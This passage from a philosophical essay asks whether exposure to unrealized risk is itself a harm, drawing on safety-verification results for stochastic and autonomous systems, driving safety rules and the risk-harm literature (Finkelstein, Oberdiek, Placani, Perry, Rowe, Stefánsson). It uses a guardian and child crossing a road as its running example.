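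A mathematical result makes the problem harder to dismiss as excessive caution. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, study a system subject to random disturbances that are limited in size and independent from one step to the next. The system makes no choices, like a guardian with fixed habits. They prove that some state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if there is a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Without such a set, the system is certain to fail eventually, wherever it starts. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) notes that a system whose disturbances have no upper limit will also eventually leave the safe set with probability one.

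Children grow up, so a guardian doesn't need a guarantee that lasts forever. But a shorter period doesn't help if the worst case can happen in the next second. A defender of the definition has to either restrict what others might do or accept some probability of injury.

Bajcsy and Fisac allow for the first option. A designer can prepare for every action that is physically possible, or only for those one could expect of a person in that situation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their version on the duty of care in tort law, under which drivers may make reasonable assumptions about other people. Their rule for the smallest safe gap behind another car is

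gap = max{ 0, *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)² / 2*b* − *v*f² / 2*B* }

where *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to *a* while it responds, and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, ρ is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The gap is then about 40 metres. If the front car might stop dead, the last term disappears and the gap grows to about 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that drivers who assumed this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to settle the values.

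A guardian could similarly make holding the child's hand count as safe again by assuming that cars stay on the road. But he would only be ignoring the cars that don't, and the events he ignores could be more likely than the ones he prepares for. For example, a car mounting the pavement may well be more likely than a sensible ten-year-old bolting into traffic.

### A threshold for risk

The other option is to count exposure as harm only above some level of risk. Suppose the child three metres from the kerb, with her guardian four metres behind, has a probability of 0.1 of running on into the road, and a probability of 0.02 of being hit by a car if she does. Her risk of being hit is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, which counts as harm if the threshold is 0.001 but not if it is 0.01.

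*Anticipatory Navigation in Crowds by Probabilistic Prediction of Pedestrian Future Movements* (2020) does something similar for a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot's planner treats a collision as happening once its probability exceeds a threshold. This is a sensible way to plan a route, but it isn't a reason to think that the pedestrian has suffered anything.

A threshold on probability alone treats a risk of a grazed knee the same as an equal risk of death. Tait's threshold avoids this because it applies to expected damage. Someone still has to choose a number for either threshold. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million for each hour of human driving, and suggest that the public would accept self-driving cars only at one in a billion. The second figure is an estimate of what people will tolerate, and it's hard to see how it could also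 be the point at which a risk starts to harm them.

It is also hard to tell whether a system meets such a standard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that an event with a small probability *p* has at least a 13% chance of never occurring in 1/*p* independent trials. A billion hours of driving without a death, or roughly thirty billion miles, would therefore still leave some doubt. Similarly, a few hundred uneventful crossings can't show a parent that the risk is below one in a thousand. Another question is what these probabilities are and whose estimates should count.

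### How small risks add up

A risk of 1 in 100,000 a day sounds negligible. Over ten years, or 3,650 days, the probability of at least one injury is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 3.6%

More generally, if the probability of failure is at most ε at each step, the probability of getting through *H* steps safely is at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) similarly turns a limit on the risk at each step into a guarantee over many steps. Such guarantees weaken as *H* grows. If the threshold for harm is a risk of 0.001 per crossing, a child who crosses a road once a day at a risk of 0.0009 has about a 96% chance of being hit by a car within ten years, although no single crossing counts as harm.

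For this reason, *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) works with the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps. To keep the ten-year risk below 1%, a guardian would have to keep the daily risk below about 1 in 363,000. This deals with the daily crossings, but it makes harm depend on what happens on other days. A single crossing with a risk of 0.002 is well within the 1% limit if the child otherwise stays at home. If she makes the same crossing every week, she exceeds the limit in the sixth week, and it isn't obvious whether the sixth crossing harmed her or all six did.

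A similar problem arises when people share the care of a child. Suppose her father and her grandmother each expose her to a total risk of 0.6%. Her combined risk is about 1.2%, which is above the 1% threshold even though neither of them exceeded it alone.

Risks also add up across people, which matters for institutions. If a million self-driving cars each drive for an hour a day, at a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours, their operator can expect a fatal accident about every thousand days. Each passenger's risk on any given day is tiny. If risk counted as harm only when a person's daily risk passed some threshold, the operator would harm nobody until an accident happened, even though it could predict roughly how many there would be.

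### "Ought implies can"

Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If they are right, it seems unfair to hold a system responsible for harm when it could not have prevented the risk.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) make this point formally in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*. They use deontic logic, the logic of obligation, to examine the driving rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, beginning with "Do not hit someone from behind". The obvious translation of this rule is that the car ought to ensure that no such collision happens. But the car can't comply if, through no fault of its own, every possible future contains a collision.

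Their revised rule is that the car ought not to *deliberately* ensure a collision. In their logic, an agent deliberately ensures an outcome if two things hold:

- The outcome happens in every future that the agent's choice leaves open.
- Before the choice, at least one possible future did not contain the outcome.

When a collision is unavoidable, the second condition fails, so the car satisfies the revised rule whatever it does. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add that an engineer should still find out why the situation arose, but they treat this as a separate job.

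The revised rule would be far too lenient for a guardian, whose duty of care must require more than not guaranteeing an injury. Suppose a child is three metres from the kerb and her guardian, two metres behind her, stands still. She might run into the road or stop, so he has not ensured that a car hits her, and he has therefore kept to the rule.

A defender of the broad definition can reply that harm isn't the same as blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian who steps out against a red light when a car is too close to stop. They conclude that the car is not responsible, but the pedestrian is still hurt. Defining safety by blame can also permit dangerous behaviour. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) defines a robot as safe if it can never be to blame for a collision. One version of this standard requires only that the robot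 has stopped before any collision, but the paper notes that the robot could then stop somewhere that leaves others no way to avoid hitting it. A stricter version also requires the robot to leave others room to manoeuvre.

This reply works better for "the child is in a harmed state" than for "the guardian harmed the child", which most people hear as an accusation.

A better reply is that the fault may lie in an earlier choice. The principle of alternative possibilities, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt named in 1969 in order to reject it, says that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) applies this principle to decisions that people make in turn, holding an agent responsible for an outcome if the agent had a strategy that could have prevented it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) makes explicit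 that having such a strategy at some point in the process is enough. In its example, three agents are each responsible for a missile launch because each could have stopped it. The paper finds the points where an agent had such a strategy by working backwards from the outcomes, much as the removal procedure does.

Suppose the child starts running six metres from the kerb while her guardian, one metre behind her, stands looking at his phone. She runs one metre each second, so after two seconds she is four metres from the kerb and he is three metres behind her. If he starts running now, he will gain a metre on her each second and reach her before the kerb. If he reads for one more second, she will be three metres from the kerb and he will be four metres behind her. He can't be sure of preventing an injury then, though he could have been sure a second earlier.

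In general, a system that starts in a safe state always has an action that keeps the person safe, so it can leave the safe states only by failing to take such an action. On the second reading, then, the definition never holds such a system responsible for an outcome it could not have prevented, as long as the system had enough information to choose the right action. The objection still applies to the first reading, where no such action ever existed.

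*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes one notion of responsibility that requires agents to have known they could avoid the event, and another that does not. The knowledge condition matters because, without some such limit, we could almost always point to an earlier choice, such as the guardian's choice not to keep the child at home. But a guardian can't always excuse himself by saying he didn't know. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a driver who hits a child hidden behind a parked car and says, "but I couldn't see him". They note that the usual answer is that he should have been more careful, which here means slowing down because he couldn't see.

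The argument about earlier choices depends on some states being strictly safe, so a threshold weakens it. If the father waits for the green light and a driver runs the red one, his daughter's risk jumps from well below the threshold to far above it. She now counts as harmed even if the car misses her, so the original objection returns. A defender could judge the father by the risk when he chose to cross, but this would give up the idea that harm depends on the state the child is in.

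The argument also doesn't help a system that starts outside the safe states, such as a paramedic who arrives when the patient is already dying. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) suggests a way to handle this. It explores computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child, using a small artificial world where people ask for water and must get it within two steps. Sometimes the water is poisoned. With two steps left, the carer can replace the water and serve it on the next step. If the carer does another task instead, nobody suffers immediately, but it must then either give poisoned water or miss the deadline.

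Balogh scores each action by the worst harm that could follow if the carer then acts as well as possible. Poisoning counts as 1, a missed deadline as 0.8 and no harm as 0. With two steps left, replacing the water scores 0 and putting it off scores 0.8, even though the delay has not yet hurt anyone. A carer who takes over with one step left can't do better than 0.8. Balogh proves that the lowest available score never rises if the carer always chooses an action with that score. One could therefore say that a carer does harm by letting the lowest available score rise. The paramedic would then do no harm by arriving to find a dying patient, but would do harm by wasting a chance to save him.

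## Arguments that being at risk is itself a harm

Defenders of the broad definition who call a safe crossing a harm need an argument that being at risk is bad for a person even when nothing bad results.

Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, asks what makes it sometimes wrong to impose a pure risk. One popular answer is that risk is itself harmful, which Maheshwari divided into two claims in earlier work. The constitutive claim is that being at risk *is* a way of being worse off, as being in pain is. The contingent claim is that risk makes people worse off through its effects, such as fear. The danger had no effect on the six-year-old who crossed a busy road without noticing the cars, so only a constitutive argument could show that it harmed her. Maheshwari rejects the two main constitutive arguments and accepts the contingent argument, though she thinks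 it covers few cases.

### An interest in a low chance of injury

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, builds on Feinberg's idea that harm is a setback to interests. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever sets back a person's legitimate interests harms that person.
2. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks of injury.
3. Exposure to such a risk sets back this interest, whether or not an injury follows.
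4. So exposure to such a risk is a harm.

Finkelstein gives the example of someone who neglects to repair an aeroplane's engine and then flies passengers in the aeroplane. She measures a risk by how often the bad outcome happens to people in the same position. People who fly in defective aeroplanes die more often than people who fly in sound ones, so the defective engine puts the passengers in a group with a higher death rate. On her view, this makes them worse off during the flight, even if they later land safely. By the same reasoning, a chance of something good is a benefit even if the good thing never happens.

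The six-year-old moves from a safe group to a dangerous one when she steps off the kerb. If the second premise is true of children, she is harmed until she reaches the far pavement, and it is still true afterwards that she was harmed.

One argument that being at risk is itself a harm compares it to losing a lottery ticket. Suppose someone steals a ticket the day before the draw, and its number doesn't come up. The thief seems to have taken something from the owner, even though she would have won nothing. If a chance of winning is worth having, a chance of injury is presumably worth avoiding. The comparison is imperfect because the owner could have sold her ticket, but no one can sell their freedom from a risk of injury.

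The best objection is that people care about risk only because they care about injury. Perry holds that the interest in not being at risk is second-order, derived from core interests such as life and health, and that only a setback to a core interest is a harm. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, examines lawsuits over product defects that have not yet injured anybody and concludes that risk alone does not set back any interest.

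A defender can reply that a derived interest may still be important enough for its loss to count as harm. A thief harms people by taking their money, even though they want it mostly for what it buys, and Perry's own list of core interests includes some interests in property. But a thief usually leaves his victim short of something later, while the child who reached the far pavement safely has lost nothing that safety protects. A closer comparison is a neighbour who borrows someone's fire extinguisher for a week without asking and returns it before there is any fire. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the owner was worse off that week, and the dispute about risk-harm is more or less the same question. Feinberg's list of welfare interests doesn't settle it, because it includes a *sense* of security, which a child who never noticed the traffic kept throughout.

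Treating risk as a harm may also count the same harm twice. Suppose a car does hit the child and breaks her leg. If the risk had already harmed her, she seems to have suffered two harms, the risk and the broken leg, which is odd because her injury is no worse than any other broken leg. If a risk of being at risk is a further harm, the harms could multiply without end. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd makes a related objection, that it is circular to call a risk of harm a harm.

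Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, answers all these objections by separating the harm of the risky action from the harm that might result. The risk is a risk of the second harm, so the account is not circular. If the second harm happens, it includes the first, as a plant includes the seed it grew from, so the two should not be added together. The endless series also seems less worrying when the probabilities are multiplied. A child with a one-in-ten chance of having to cross a road where the risk of injury is one in a thousand faces a one-in-ten-thousand risk of injury, and there is no further harm to add to that.

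However, Finkelstein's second premise is about *unwanted* risks, and she goes on to use "interest" to mean what a person wants. On Feinberg's view, a child has a stake in her health whatever she wants, and one could say the same about her safety. But on Finkelstein's view, whether the traffic harmed the child seems to depend on whether she minded it.

### Wanting to be safe

In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends a version of the argument that makes desire explicit, while describing it as widely unpopular. The reasoning is:

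1. How well a person is doing depends on whether things are as she wants them to be.
2. Most people want not to be at serious risk of injury.
3. While such a person is at serious risk, things are not as she wants them to be.
4. So she is worse off while she is at risk, even if no injury follows.

A person doesn't have to know about a risk to be worse off because of it. If someone wants her diary to stay private and her brother reads it, she doesn't get what she wants, even if she never finds out. It also doesn't matter where the risk came from. A man who wants to be safe but absent-mindedly wanders into traffic is worse off until he reaches the other side.

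The six-year-old is a harder case for a desire account because she may not want to avoid the traffic. Her ignorance of it doesn't stop the account from applying to her, for the same reason as in the diary case. But if she has never thought about traffic, the second premise isn't true of her, and if she finds dodging cars exciting, the crossing gives her what she wants. Maheshwari raises the same problem about Finkelstein's aeroplane. A newborn baby on board has no views about flying, and another passenger might like defective aeroplanes because the danger thrills him. A desire account implies that the faulty engine harms neither of them.

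A defender could say that the child surely wants not to be hurt, since she has fallen off things before. But that isn't the same as wanting not to be at risk, and if she reaches the far side unhurt, she has got what she wanted. Maheshwari adds that, on common versions of the theory, the badness of a frustrated desire is its strength multiplied by how long it is frustrated. If the desire not to be injured has a strength of 10 and a risk frustrates it for one hour, the harm is 10 × 1 = 10 whether the risk was 1% or 50%, though the larger risk is surely worse. One could answer that people want more strongly to avoid a 50% risk than a 1% risk, but that answer again depends on desires about risk itself, which the six-year-old may not have.

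Her guardian has them, of course. He wants her to be safe, but if frustrating his desire harms anybody, it harms him.

Another reply appeals to what the child would want if she understood her situation. An informed six-year-old would presumably want to stay out of the traffic, but that depends on how much she knows. If she knew everything, she would know that no car was going to hit her and have no reason to mind. Jonathan Herington has made a similar argument against Finkelstein, that a theory based on people's actual desires is implausible and one based on ideal desires can't account for risk. To get the right answer about the child, a defender has to give her about as much knowledge as a sensible adult and no more. Her own desires then contribute very little to the argument, which is really about what is good for her.

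Even for adults, it is hard to say which desire matters. If people want to be free from all risk, then nearly every action harms somebody, because nearly every action carries some risk to others. Maheshwari thinks this stretches the word "harm" too far and makes the duty not to harm people trivial. A definition this broad also wouldn't help a guardian decide whether to walk or drive a child to school, since either choice would harm the child.

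Suppose instead that people want only to avoid particular risks, such as a 50% risk of dying in a plane crash. Maheshwari replies that a risk can frustrate such a desire under one description but not under another. Her passenger faces a 50% risk as someone who flies in a defective aeroplane and a 5% risk as someone who flies on a Thursday. Both figures could be correct, since each is a frequency in a group he belongs to, so the risk seems both to harm him and not to harm him. This objection is less convincing than the one about the baby, because the passenger could reasonably say that he wants to avoid flying with the defective engine, whatever day it is.

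### Losing safe options

John Oberdiek, also a legal philosopher, argues that risk takes away safe options. He draws on Joseph Raz, for whom an autonomous person is the author of her own life. His argument can also do without any desire to avoid the risk:

1. People have an interest in autonomy, which requires an adequate range of acceptable options.
2. Putting someone at risk can make an option unacceptable, much as laying a trap on a path makes it unacceptable to walk there.
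3. Losing acceptable options can set back the interest in autonomy, even if the person never steps in the trap.
4. So putting someone at risk can harm her even if no injury follows.

In one of Oberdiek's examples, someone shoots at a man who never notices, and the bullet passes just beside his head. One step to the left would have killed him, so for a moment he was less free to move safely. Similarly, for a few seconds the six-year-old in the road can't safely stop or turn back for a dropped glove, though she doesn't know it.

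Raz himself stresses that autonomy depends more on the variety of a person's options than on their number, and Maheshwari uses this against Oberdiek. If somebody lays a trap on one path and the walker has several others to choose from, his autonomy hardly changes. The same seems true of a child who briefly loses the option of turning back. Oberdiek's argument works better for a child who lives beside a fast road with nowhere to cross. The road may cut her off from the park and most of her friends for years, even if no car ever comes near her. That is a real loss to a child who stays at home, but not to one who crosses unhurt, because she still gets to the park.

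Oberdiek also holds that the possibility of injury reduces autonomy, whatever its probability. Maheshwari points out that a trap outside someone's door would then reduce his autonomy equally whether it worked one time in two or one time in two hundred. Oberdiek could answer that an option becomes less acceptable as the danger grows. This seems sensible, but he would then have to give up the idea that mere possibility is enough.

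It is also unclear whether lost autonomy is a harm in Feinberg's sense. Feinberg's welfare interests are interests in things people need to pursue their other goals, whereas Raz sees autonomy as part of a good life and not merely a means to one. Maheshwari therefore doubts that Oberdiek can just add autonomy to Feinberg's list of welfare interests. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, treat the autonomy account as a rival to the view that pure risks are harms, and they object to both. A defender could drop Feinberg and say that losing autonomy is bad for people in its own right, but this would still not explain how being at risk harms small children.

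Maheshwari describes a baby crawling towards a trap. The baby has no autonomy for the trap to reduce, but she is in obvious danger. A six-year-old in the road has some ability to choose, but she loses very little autonomy by being there. One could say she has an interest in growing up to be autonomous. An injury might damage that interest, but a car that misses her leaves all her later options open.

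Another problem with the argument is that, if harm is a matter of lost options, careful guardians may do more harm than careless ones. Holding a child's hand takes away options, and keeping her indoors takes away many more. Oberdiek could reply that only acceptable options count, and that running into traffic isn't one. But holding her hand also stops her from doing many harmless things.

The argument does help the broad definition in one way, because it also applies to risks that no one imposes. Oberdiek writes about risks that people impose on each other, but a landslip can make a path as unusable as traps can.

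### Aiming at someone

Placani doubts that lost options explain what is wrong with shooting at people. The victim of an attempted murder would hardly complain that she couldn't step to the left. Placani also describes someone firing at a person in a coma. The patient can't move anyway, so the shot takes away no options, yet it still seems to do something bad to her.

Placani's own argument covers only risks that someone imposes intentionally, without consent and in order to cause harm. Its premises are that people have an interest in dignity, meaning in others treating them with due respect, and that aiming harm at someone sets back this interest before any injury occurs. Since Placani, like Feinberg, understands harm as a setback to interests, it follows that imposing such a risk can harm a person even if no injury results. For example, Placani thinks a mother is already worse off when her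 daughter takes aim from a distance to murder her, even if a passing car then blocks the daughter's view and stops her.

This avoids Perry's objection, because Perry counts dignity among the core interests. It should also cover a small child as easily as a patient in a coma. If a driver steers at the six-year-old and misses, he has harmed her on this account, even if she was looking the other way. She is too young to consent to much, but Placani uses "consent" broadly enough to include what a reasonable person would accept, so the risks of an ordinary walk to school presumably do not count as imposed without her consent.

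Ordinary drivers are not aiming at the child, though, and neither is a guardian looking at his phone. Placani does not extend the argument to Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race more exciting. Martin intends the danger, but an injury would devastate him. Placani allows that reckless and negligent risks can also damage dignity, but does not try to work out which ones do. The argument might cover the guardian with the phone, since ignoring a child near traffic shows little regard for her. But a guardian who could not have done anything shows her no disrespect. The argument also does not apply to a risk that nobody imposed, such as the undetected heart condition in Stefánsson's example.

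A stronger objection, from Rowe, is that the insult does not depend on the risk. Someone who pulls the trigger of a gun she wrongly believes is loaded insults her victim just as much as if it were loaded, although he was never in danger. Placani's argument requires a real increase in the chance of injury, but it isn't clear what this increase adds to the insult. If it adds nothing, the harm lies in the attacker's contempt, and Placani has not shown that risk harms anyone.

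Placani's answer to the worry about double counting also fits badly with an appeal to dignity. Someone wounded in an attempted murder seems to suffer an insult as well as a wound, unlike someone wounded in a hunting accident, and it is hard to see how the wound could absorb the insult.

### Fear, precautions and peace of mind

The contingent argument is the least controversial. Some risks cause fear, worry and expensive precautions, which make people worse off, so these risks harm people whether or not an injury follows. A pedestrian who sees a reckless driver coming and jumps clear may be unhurt but badly shaken. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit note that fear of a danger may also force people to take difficult or costly steps to avoid it.

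Lasting dangers can do more damage. The sociologist Kai Erikson uses the term "chronic disaster" for the gradual harm that comes from long exposure to hazardous substances. People who live near a polluted site may lose their sense of security even if none of them ever falls ill. A dangerous road could harm a family in a similar way. Parents who worry about it may drive their children everywhere, and the children then miss out on exercise and time with their friends.

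All of these effects depend on what people notice or believe. By this argument, the crossing harmed the six-year-old if a blaring horn terrified her and she refused to go near a road for months, but not if she noticed nothing. Maheshwari makes the same point with a blindfolded pedestrian who doesn't see a reckless driver coming towards him. He is in as much danger as anyone else would be, but he feels no distress, so by this argument he isn't harmed. A nervous child may therefore suffer more harm on a quiet street than an oblivious child does on a motorway.

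Even when someone is afraid, the risk may not be what harms him. Maheshwari imagines a person who thinks a reckless driver has a 50% chance of hitting him, when the real chance is one in a thousand. His distress seems to come from his mistake. The risk still seems to contribute, since he would have had nothing to be mistaken about if nobody had been driving recklessly. But people can be just as frightened when there is no danger at all, as a hoax bomb threat shows.

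The argument also has a strange implication for guardians. If distress is the only harm in a risk that comes to nothing, a guardian can prevent the harm by keeping the child ignorant of the risk. Warning her about cars would harm her a little by distressing her, and the only reason to do it would be that it makes an injury less likely.

The argument also gives little support to the broad definition. Fear and lost sleep are harms on any account, so someone who thinks risk itself never harms anyone can accept the whole argument. Maheshwari takes cases like the blindfolded pedestrian to show that harm can't generally explain why imposing pure risks is wrong. Maheshwari's later paper starts from a different idea, that the wrongness of risking an injury is related to the wrongness of inflicting one.

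### How much unprevented risk each argument covers

The arguments differ most over people who don't know they are at risk or are too young to have a view about it. The table applies the arguments to four risks that never materialize. "Interest" here means an interest in safety that people have regardless of what they want, like the interest in health on Feinberg's account.

| Risk | Interest | Desire | Autonomy | Dignity | Effects |
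| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A six-year-old crosses among ordinary traffic and notices nothing | Harm | Harm only if she wants to avoid the risk | Doubtful | No harm | No harm |
| A baby has a heart condition that nobody ever discovers | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| A driver steers at a sleeping baby and misses | Harm | No harm | No harm | Harm | No harm |
| A man knows that his house could flood, but it never does | Harm | Harm if he minds | Harm if it rules out enough of his plans | No harm | Harm if he worries or pays for defences |

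The desire argument would support a narrower definition, that a system harms people by leaving them exposed to risks they don't want. That definition might suit a nurse who looks after competent adults, but it leaves out many of the people who most need care. The dignity argument would leave out nearly everything a carer does by mistake or omission, and the autonomy argument would at best cover dangers that restrict how an older child or an adult can live.

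Only an interest in safety covers every unprevented risk. It also explains why the child in the kerb example stops being harmed when her guardian gets close enough to catch her, since her chance of injury has fallen. But it implies that the small risk that remains when he is holding her hand is also a harm.

A defender could accept this and measure the harm by expected damage, as Tait does, but without a threshold. A slight increase in risk would then increase the harm only slightly. But the broad definition covers only whether a system has harmed someone, so it would have to be rewritten to cover how much. Alternatively, a defender could hold that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding only the risks that others could reasonably be expected to spare them. Everyday risks would then not count as harm, but the definition would cover only some unprevented risks.

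Both forms of the argument are about the condition of the person at risk. A lorry that is about to crash through a child's bedroom wall sets back her interest in safety before it hits the house, but it doesn't follow that her parents, asleep next door, have harmed her. The passengers in Finkelstein's example were at risk because somebody had neglected an engine. To show that the parents harmed their daughter, a defender would have to find something comparable that they did or failed to do.

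## The argument from probability against risk as harm

The six-year-old crossed without injury. An interest in safety can explain how the crossing still harmed her only if her risk was a fact about her situation, and it may instead have been a fact about how little anyone knew. Perry and Rowe both argue from the nature of probability that risk is not a harm, and Stefánsson has replied to Rowe.

### What "1 in 500" can mean

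The claim that the child had a 1 in 500 chance of being hit might describe how confident a particular person is. A guardian with this degree of confidence would think £2 a fair premium for insurance that paid £1,000 if a car hit the child. Rowe points out that there is no "true" probability in this sense, because people with different evidence and prior beliefs arrive at different figures.

A probability might instead describe what the evidence supports. A guardian who is convinced that nobody drives on Sundays may put the chance at zero, but if he has seen plenty of Sunday traffic, his evidence supports a higher figure. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, call this epistemic probability and distinguish it from what anyone believes, because people can miscalculate badly.

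A third meaning is a frequency: a car hits the child in one out of every 500 crossings like hers. Rowe says that Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Placani all use frequencies in some form.

Finally, it might be a physical chance, or propensity, a tendency in the situation itself, like an atom's tendency to decay within the hour. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* describes how professional risk analysts multiply a frequency or propensity by a measure of how bad the outcome would be. If determinism is true, the present state of the world fixes everything that happens next, so it is hard to see how a physical chance could be anything but 0 or 1. Some philosophers think it could still be something in between, and Rowe assumes this for the sake of argument.

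### The same crossing in five classes

Frequencies depend on which crossings count as similar, even though they look the most solid of the four. Suppose a town has records of 100,000 crossings by unaccompanied six-year-olds. The child in question crossed outside the rush hour, at a blind bend, with a car nearby, and arrived unhurt.

| Class of crossings | Crossings | Children hit | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
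| All | 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Outside the rush hour | 80,000 | 20 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Outside the rush hour, at the bend | 5,000 | 10 | 1 in 500 |
| Outside the rush hour, at the bend, with a car within 100 metres | 500 | 10 | 1 in 50 |
| Like hers in every detail | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All five figures are correct, as with Maheshwari's airline passenger, and they don't move steadily in one direction as the class narrows.

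People usually choose the narrowest class for which they have decent data. That gives a probability of 1 in 500 if the town recorded only times and places, but it would give 1 in 50 if the town had also put up a traffic camera. This is a sensible way to make predictions, but Perry, quoted by Handfield and Pisciotta, comments that "there is nothing magical about the particular reference class selected".

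### Perry's argument

Perry's main argument about probability, from 1995, is that neither epistemic nor objective probability can make a risk harmful. Handfield and Pisciotta reconstruct the argument.

Suppose the evidence supports a 0.25 probability that an action will injure someone, but the objective probability is zero. Perry thinks we would say that there seemed to be a risk but there wasn't one, and so nobody suffered harm. The same seems true of the child. Suppose the police had closed the road at both ends and her guardian had no way of knowing. His evidence still supports a probability of 1 in 500, but when he hears about the closure, he will presumably say that she was never in danger. A probability that only reflects our ignorance doesn't make her life any worse.

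That leaves objective probability, which Perry takes to be a frequency. Suppose someone playing Russian roulette points a gun at another person and pulls the trigger, and the chamber is empty. Among all trigger-pulls with one bullet in six chambers, the frequency of injury is 1 in 6. If determinism is true, this trigger-pull also belongs to a narrower class, those with the cylinder in exactly that position, where the frequency is 0. Every action likewise belongs to some narrow class where the frequency is either 0 or 1. So the victim either suffers an outcome-harm, which everyone already accepts as harm, or faces no risk that could count as harm.

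A defender could stop at a broader class, but our only reason to choose one class over another is that our knowledge is limited. Whether the child suffered harm last Tuesday would then depend on what the town has found out about its traffic, and a discovery next year could change the answer. Handfield and Pisciotta don't think this makes the idea of risk-harm incoherent, but they accept that risk is not itself a harm. They add that a similar argument works for other kinds of objective probability.

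A defender could reply that the frequencies are real regardless of what anyone knows, since cars did hit ten children in 5,000 crossings at the bend. But nearly all of those crossings were by other children. Finkelstein argues that a risk places someone in a group with a higher death rate. This argument works only if there is a reason why that group matters more for the person at risk than the other groups they belong to.

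Perry's dependence on determinism is a more promising target. If physical chance partly determines whether a driver looks up or a child trips, even the narrowest class could have a frequency between 0 and 1. However, this may preserve very little of the original 1 in 500 risk. Much of that risk comes from not knowing whether a car is behind the bend, which is already settled by the time the child steps off the kerb.

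In the 2003 paper, Perry puts more weight on the objection that safety is only a secondary interest. People also have an interest in others not *trying* to injure them, and one could define interests ever further removed from injury. The more remote the interest, the less plausible it is that setting it back harms anyone. Perry asks for a moral argument that a secondary interest is as important as a fundamental one, and such an argument is needed whether or not determinism is true.

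In a 2007 chapter, Perry argues that facts and science can't by themselves settle which risk one person imposed on another. We first have to decide what someone in that position ought to have known, which is a moral question. If the guardian ought to have known about the bend, he exposed the child to a risk of 1 in 500, but if he could only have been expected to know the record for the whole town, the risk was 1 in 1,000.

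### Rowe's dilemma

Rowe aims the argument at Oberdiek, Finkelstein and Placani. In outline, it runs:

1. A risk of harm is a probability of harm, and it is either subjective (dependent on someone's beliefs) or objective (independent of them).
2. A risk is itself a harm only if it sets back the interests of the person at risk.
3. A subjective risk exists only in the mind of the person imposing it.
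4. Something that exists only in one person's mind can't set back another person's interests.
5. So a subjective risk is not itself a harm.
6. If an objective risk were itself a harm, it would have to start harming at some moment, and a rational guardian of the person's interests would want to remove it.
7. There is no plausible moment at which it starts.
8. So an objective risk is not itself a harm either.

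Rowe allows that someone might still find an interest that an objective risk does set back, so the conclusion is that existing accounts fail.

For the subjective branch, Rowe uses a case in which Beth secretly aims a revolver at Adam and pulls the trigger, believing there is a 1 in 6 chance that she will kill him. Her only bullet is a blank, so Adam is in no danger.

Oberdiek would say that imposing a risk closes off safe options, as a trap on a path does. Rowe replies that the trap is really there, whereas Beth's belief changes nothing about the bench, which Adam can sit on or leave in complete safety. A defender might answer that an interest in having safe options is not material, so it could be set back without any effect on a person's body or mind, as an interest in not being betrayed can be. Rowe still finds it implausible that Beth's belief could make Adam's options worse.

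If Adam saw the gun, he might well stop thinking of the bench as safe, but any harm would come from his fear, and the risk would no longer be pure. Oberdiek could switch to objective risk, but would then face the other branch of Rowe's argument.

Rowe imagines that Beth has attached a gun to a bingo machine with twenty balls. The gun will shoot Adam the moment number 13 comes out. If another number comes out, when did the risk start to harm him?

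The harm can't have started when Beth built the machine, because there was no risk until she turned it on. It can't have started when the ball came out either, because by then the draw had settled the outcome. That leaves the moment she pressed the start button. To rule this out, Rowe supposes that a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, foresees that number 13 won't come out. A guardian who knew this would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. Rowe compares the machine to a gun that is certainly empty.

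One could object that the risk is harmful because real people can't predict the draw, but that would make the risk subjective again.

The subjective branch is the less convincing of the two. Step 3 fits Beth's confidence better than epistemic probability, since a guardian can have clear evidence of danger without concluding that the child is in danger. Rowe treats Oberdiek's view as subjective because it depends on what a reasonable person would believe on the evidence. But such a view is more vulnerable to Perry's objection that the child is no worse off if the evidence suggests there is a car but there isn't one.

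The predictor case is harder to answer. Suppose a father knew for certain that his daughter would cross the road unhurt every day until she grew up. He would presumably not pay for a crossing guard, except perhaps to spare her a fright. If safety mattered to her apart from injury, he would still have a reason to pay.

### Stefánsson's reply

Stefánsson published a reply in 2024, in the same journal as Rowe's paper. It concedes that Rowe's objections work well against subjective risks and, in a deterministic world, against frequencies. But it offers another kind of objective probability:

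1. The probability in a risk is the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have, if as well informed about the relevant facts as it is possible to be.
2. Facts outside anyone's mind determine this probability, even if no actual person has ever worked it out.
3. People have a legitimate interest in safety, whether or not they know they are in danger.
4. A risk of this kind can set back that interest.
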